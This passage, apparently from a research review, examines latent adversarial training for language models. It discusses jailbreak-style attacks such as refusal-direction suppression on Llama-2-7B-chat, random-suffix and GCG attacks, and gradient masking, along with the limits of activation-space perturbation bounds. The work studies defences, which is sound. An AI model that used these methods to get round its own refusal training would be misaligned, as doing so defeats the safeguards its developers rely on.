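Casper and colleagues also used adversarial texts written by people to test a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust performance by only about 1% more than embedding training did. In some cases, random perturbations of the same size did as well as LAT, which suggests that part of the benefit can come from noise.

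LAT can also leave a model more vulnerable to attacks designed for that model. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by suppressing a direction in its activations that is linked to refusal. Compared with a model given ordinary safety training, the LAT model resisted the attack better when the direction came from another model, but worse when it came from the LAT model itself. Tests that reuse an attack built for another model could therefore overstate robustness.

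### Which image findings carry over

Gradient masking also occurs in text models, as the overconfident DDi models showed. Raina and colleagues produced it without any training by rescaling an ordinary film-review classifier's output scores to make it extremely confident. This raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from about 20% to 59%.

A result from He and colleagues may be another sign of masking. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with a lower-compute version of LAT, which computes its perturbations on the pruned copy. Random suffixes then succeeded on 38% of texts, while GCG, which relies on gradients, succeeded on only 26%. He and colleagues suggest instead that the random suffixes exploit a bias towards one class. Running GCG for more rounds would help distinguish between these explanations.

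The experiment with pruned copies shows that attacks also need to harm the current model when training language models. These studies don't test whether LAT can collapse suddenly, as FGSM training does. One could test this by training with a single long step in activation space and then running a longer PGD attack within the same ball. Someone who tested only with text could miss such a collapse or mistake it for poor transfer.

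Some features of LAT may make a collapse less likely. Duddu and He train a number of parameters equal to about 2% of the model's, and on images Zhao and Bagchi found that training only the last layer kept FGSM training stable. LAT runs also tend to be short. Duddu and He use 60 rounds, and Assogba and colleagues train for 500 steps, so their models have less time to memorise training requests than an image model has to memorise CIFAR-10 over hundreds of passes. But Duddu and He train on only 100 records for each task, so robust overfitting remains possible. Comparing how well the same latent attack works on training requests and on new ones throughout training would reveal it.

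### What a user may type

For images, the ball of small changes around a photograph roughly describes what an attacker can do if the change must stay invisible. A person who types a prompt has no original to stay close to, and can write at any length, translate a request or put it in a story. Distance from a known prompt is also a poor guide to meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a request and a complete rewrite can keep its meaning.

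A ball in activation space doesn't solve this. It contains activations that no text can produce, as Casper and colleagues point out, and it leaves out many that text can produce. They accept this mismatch because they don't expect an attacker to have access to the activations. They intend the perturbations to prepare the model for failures that nobody has found yet.

The limit ε is therefore a training setting that developers choose by its results. He et al. used values from 0.5 to 1.5 for LAT, depending on the model, while Duddu and He used 2.0 and Assogba et al. used 6.0. These numbers aren't comparable, because the size of activations varies between layers and models. Even if we proved that a model resists every perturbation within ε, we would not know which prompts are safe.

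The attack's target can also be too narrow. Duddu and He train models to keep private details from a document out of their answers, and their inner attack tries to make the model repeat those details word for word. A user might still get the model to paraphrase the details, and the training loss doesn't penalise paraphrasing. Duddu and He therefore have another language model check every answer for indirect leaks and rewrite the ones it flags.
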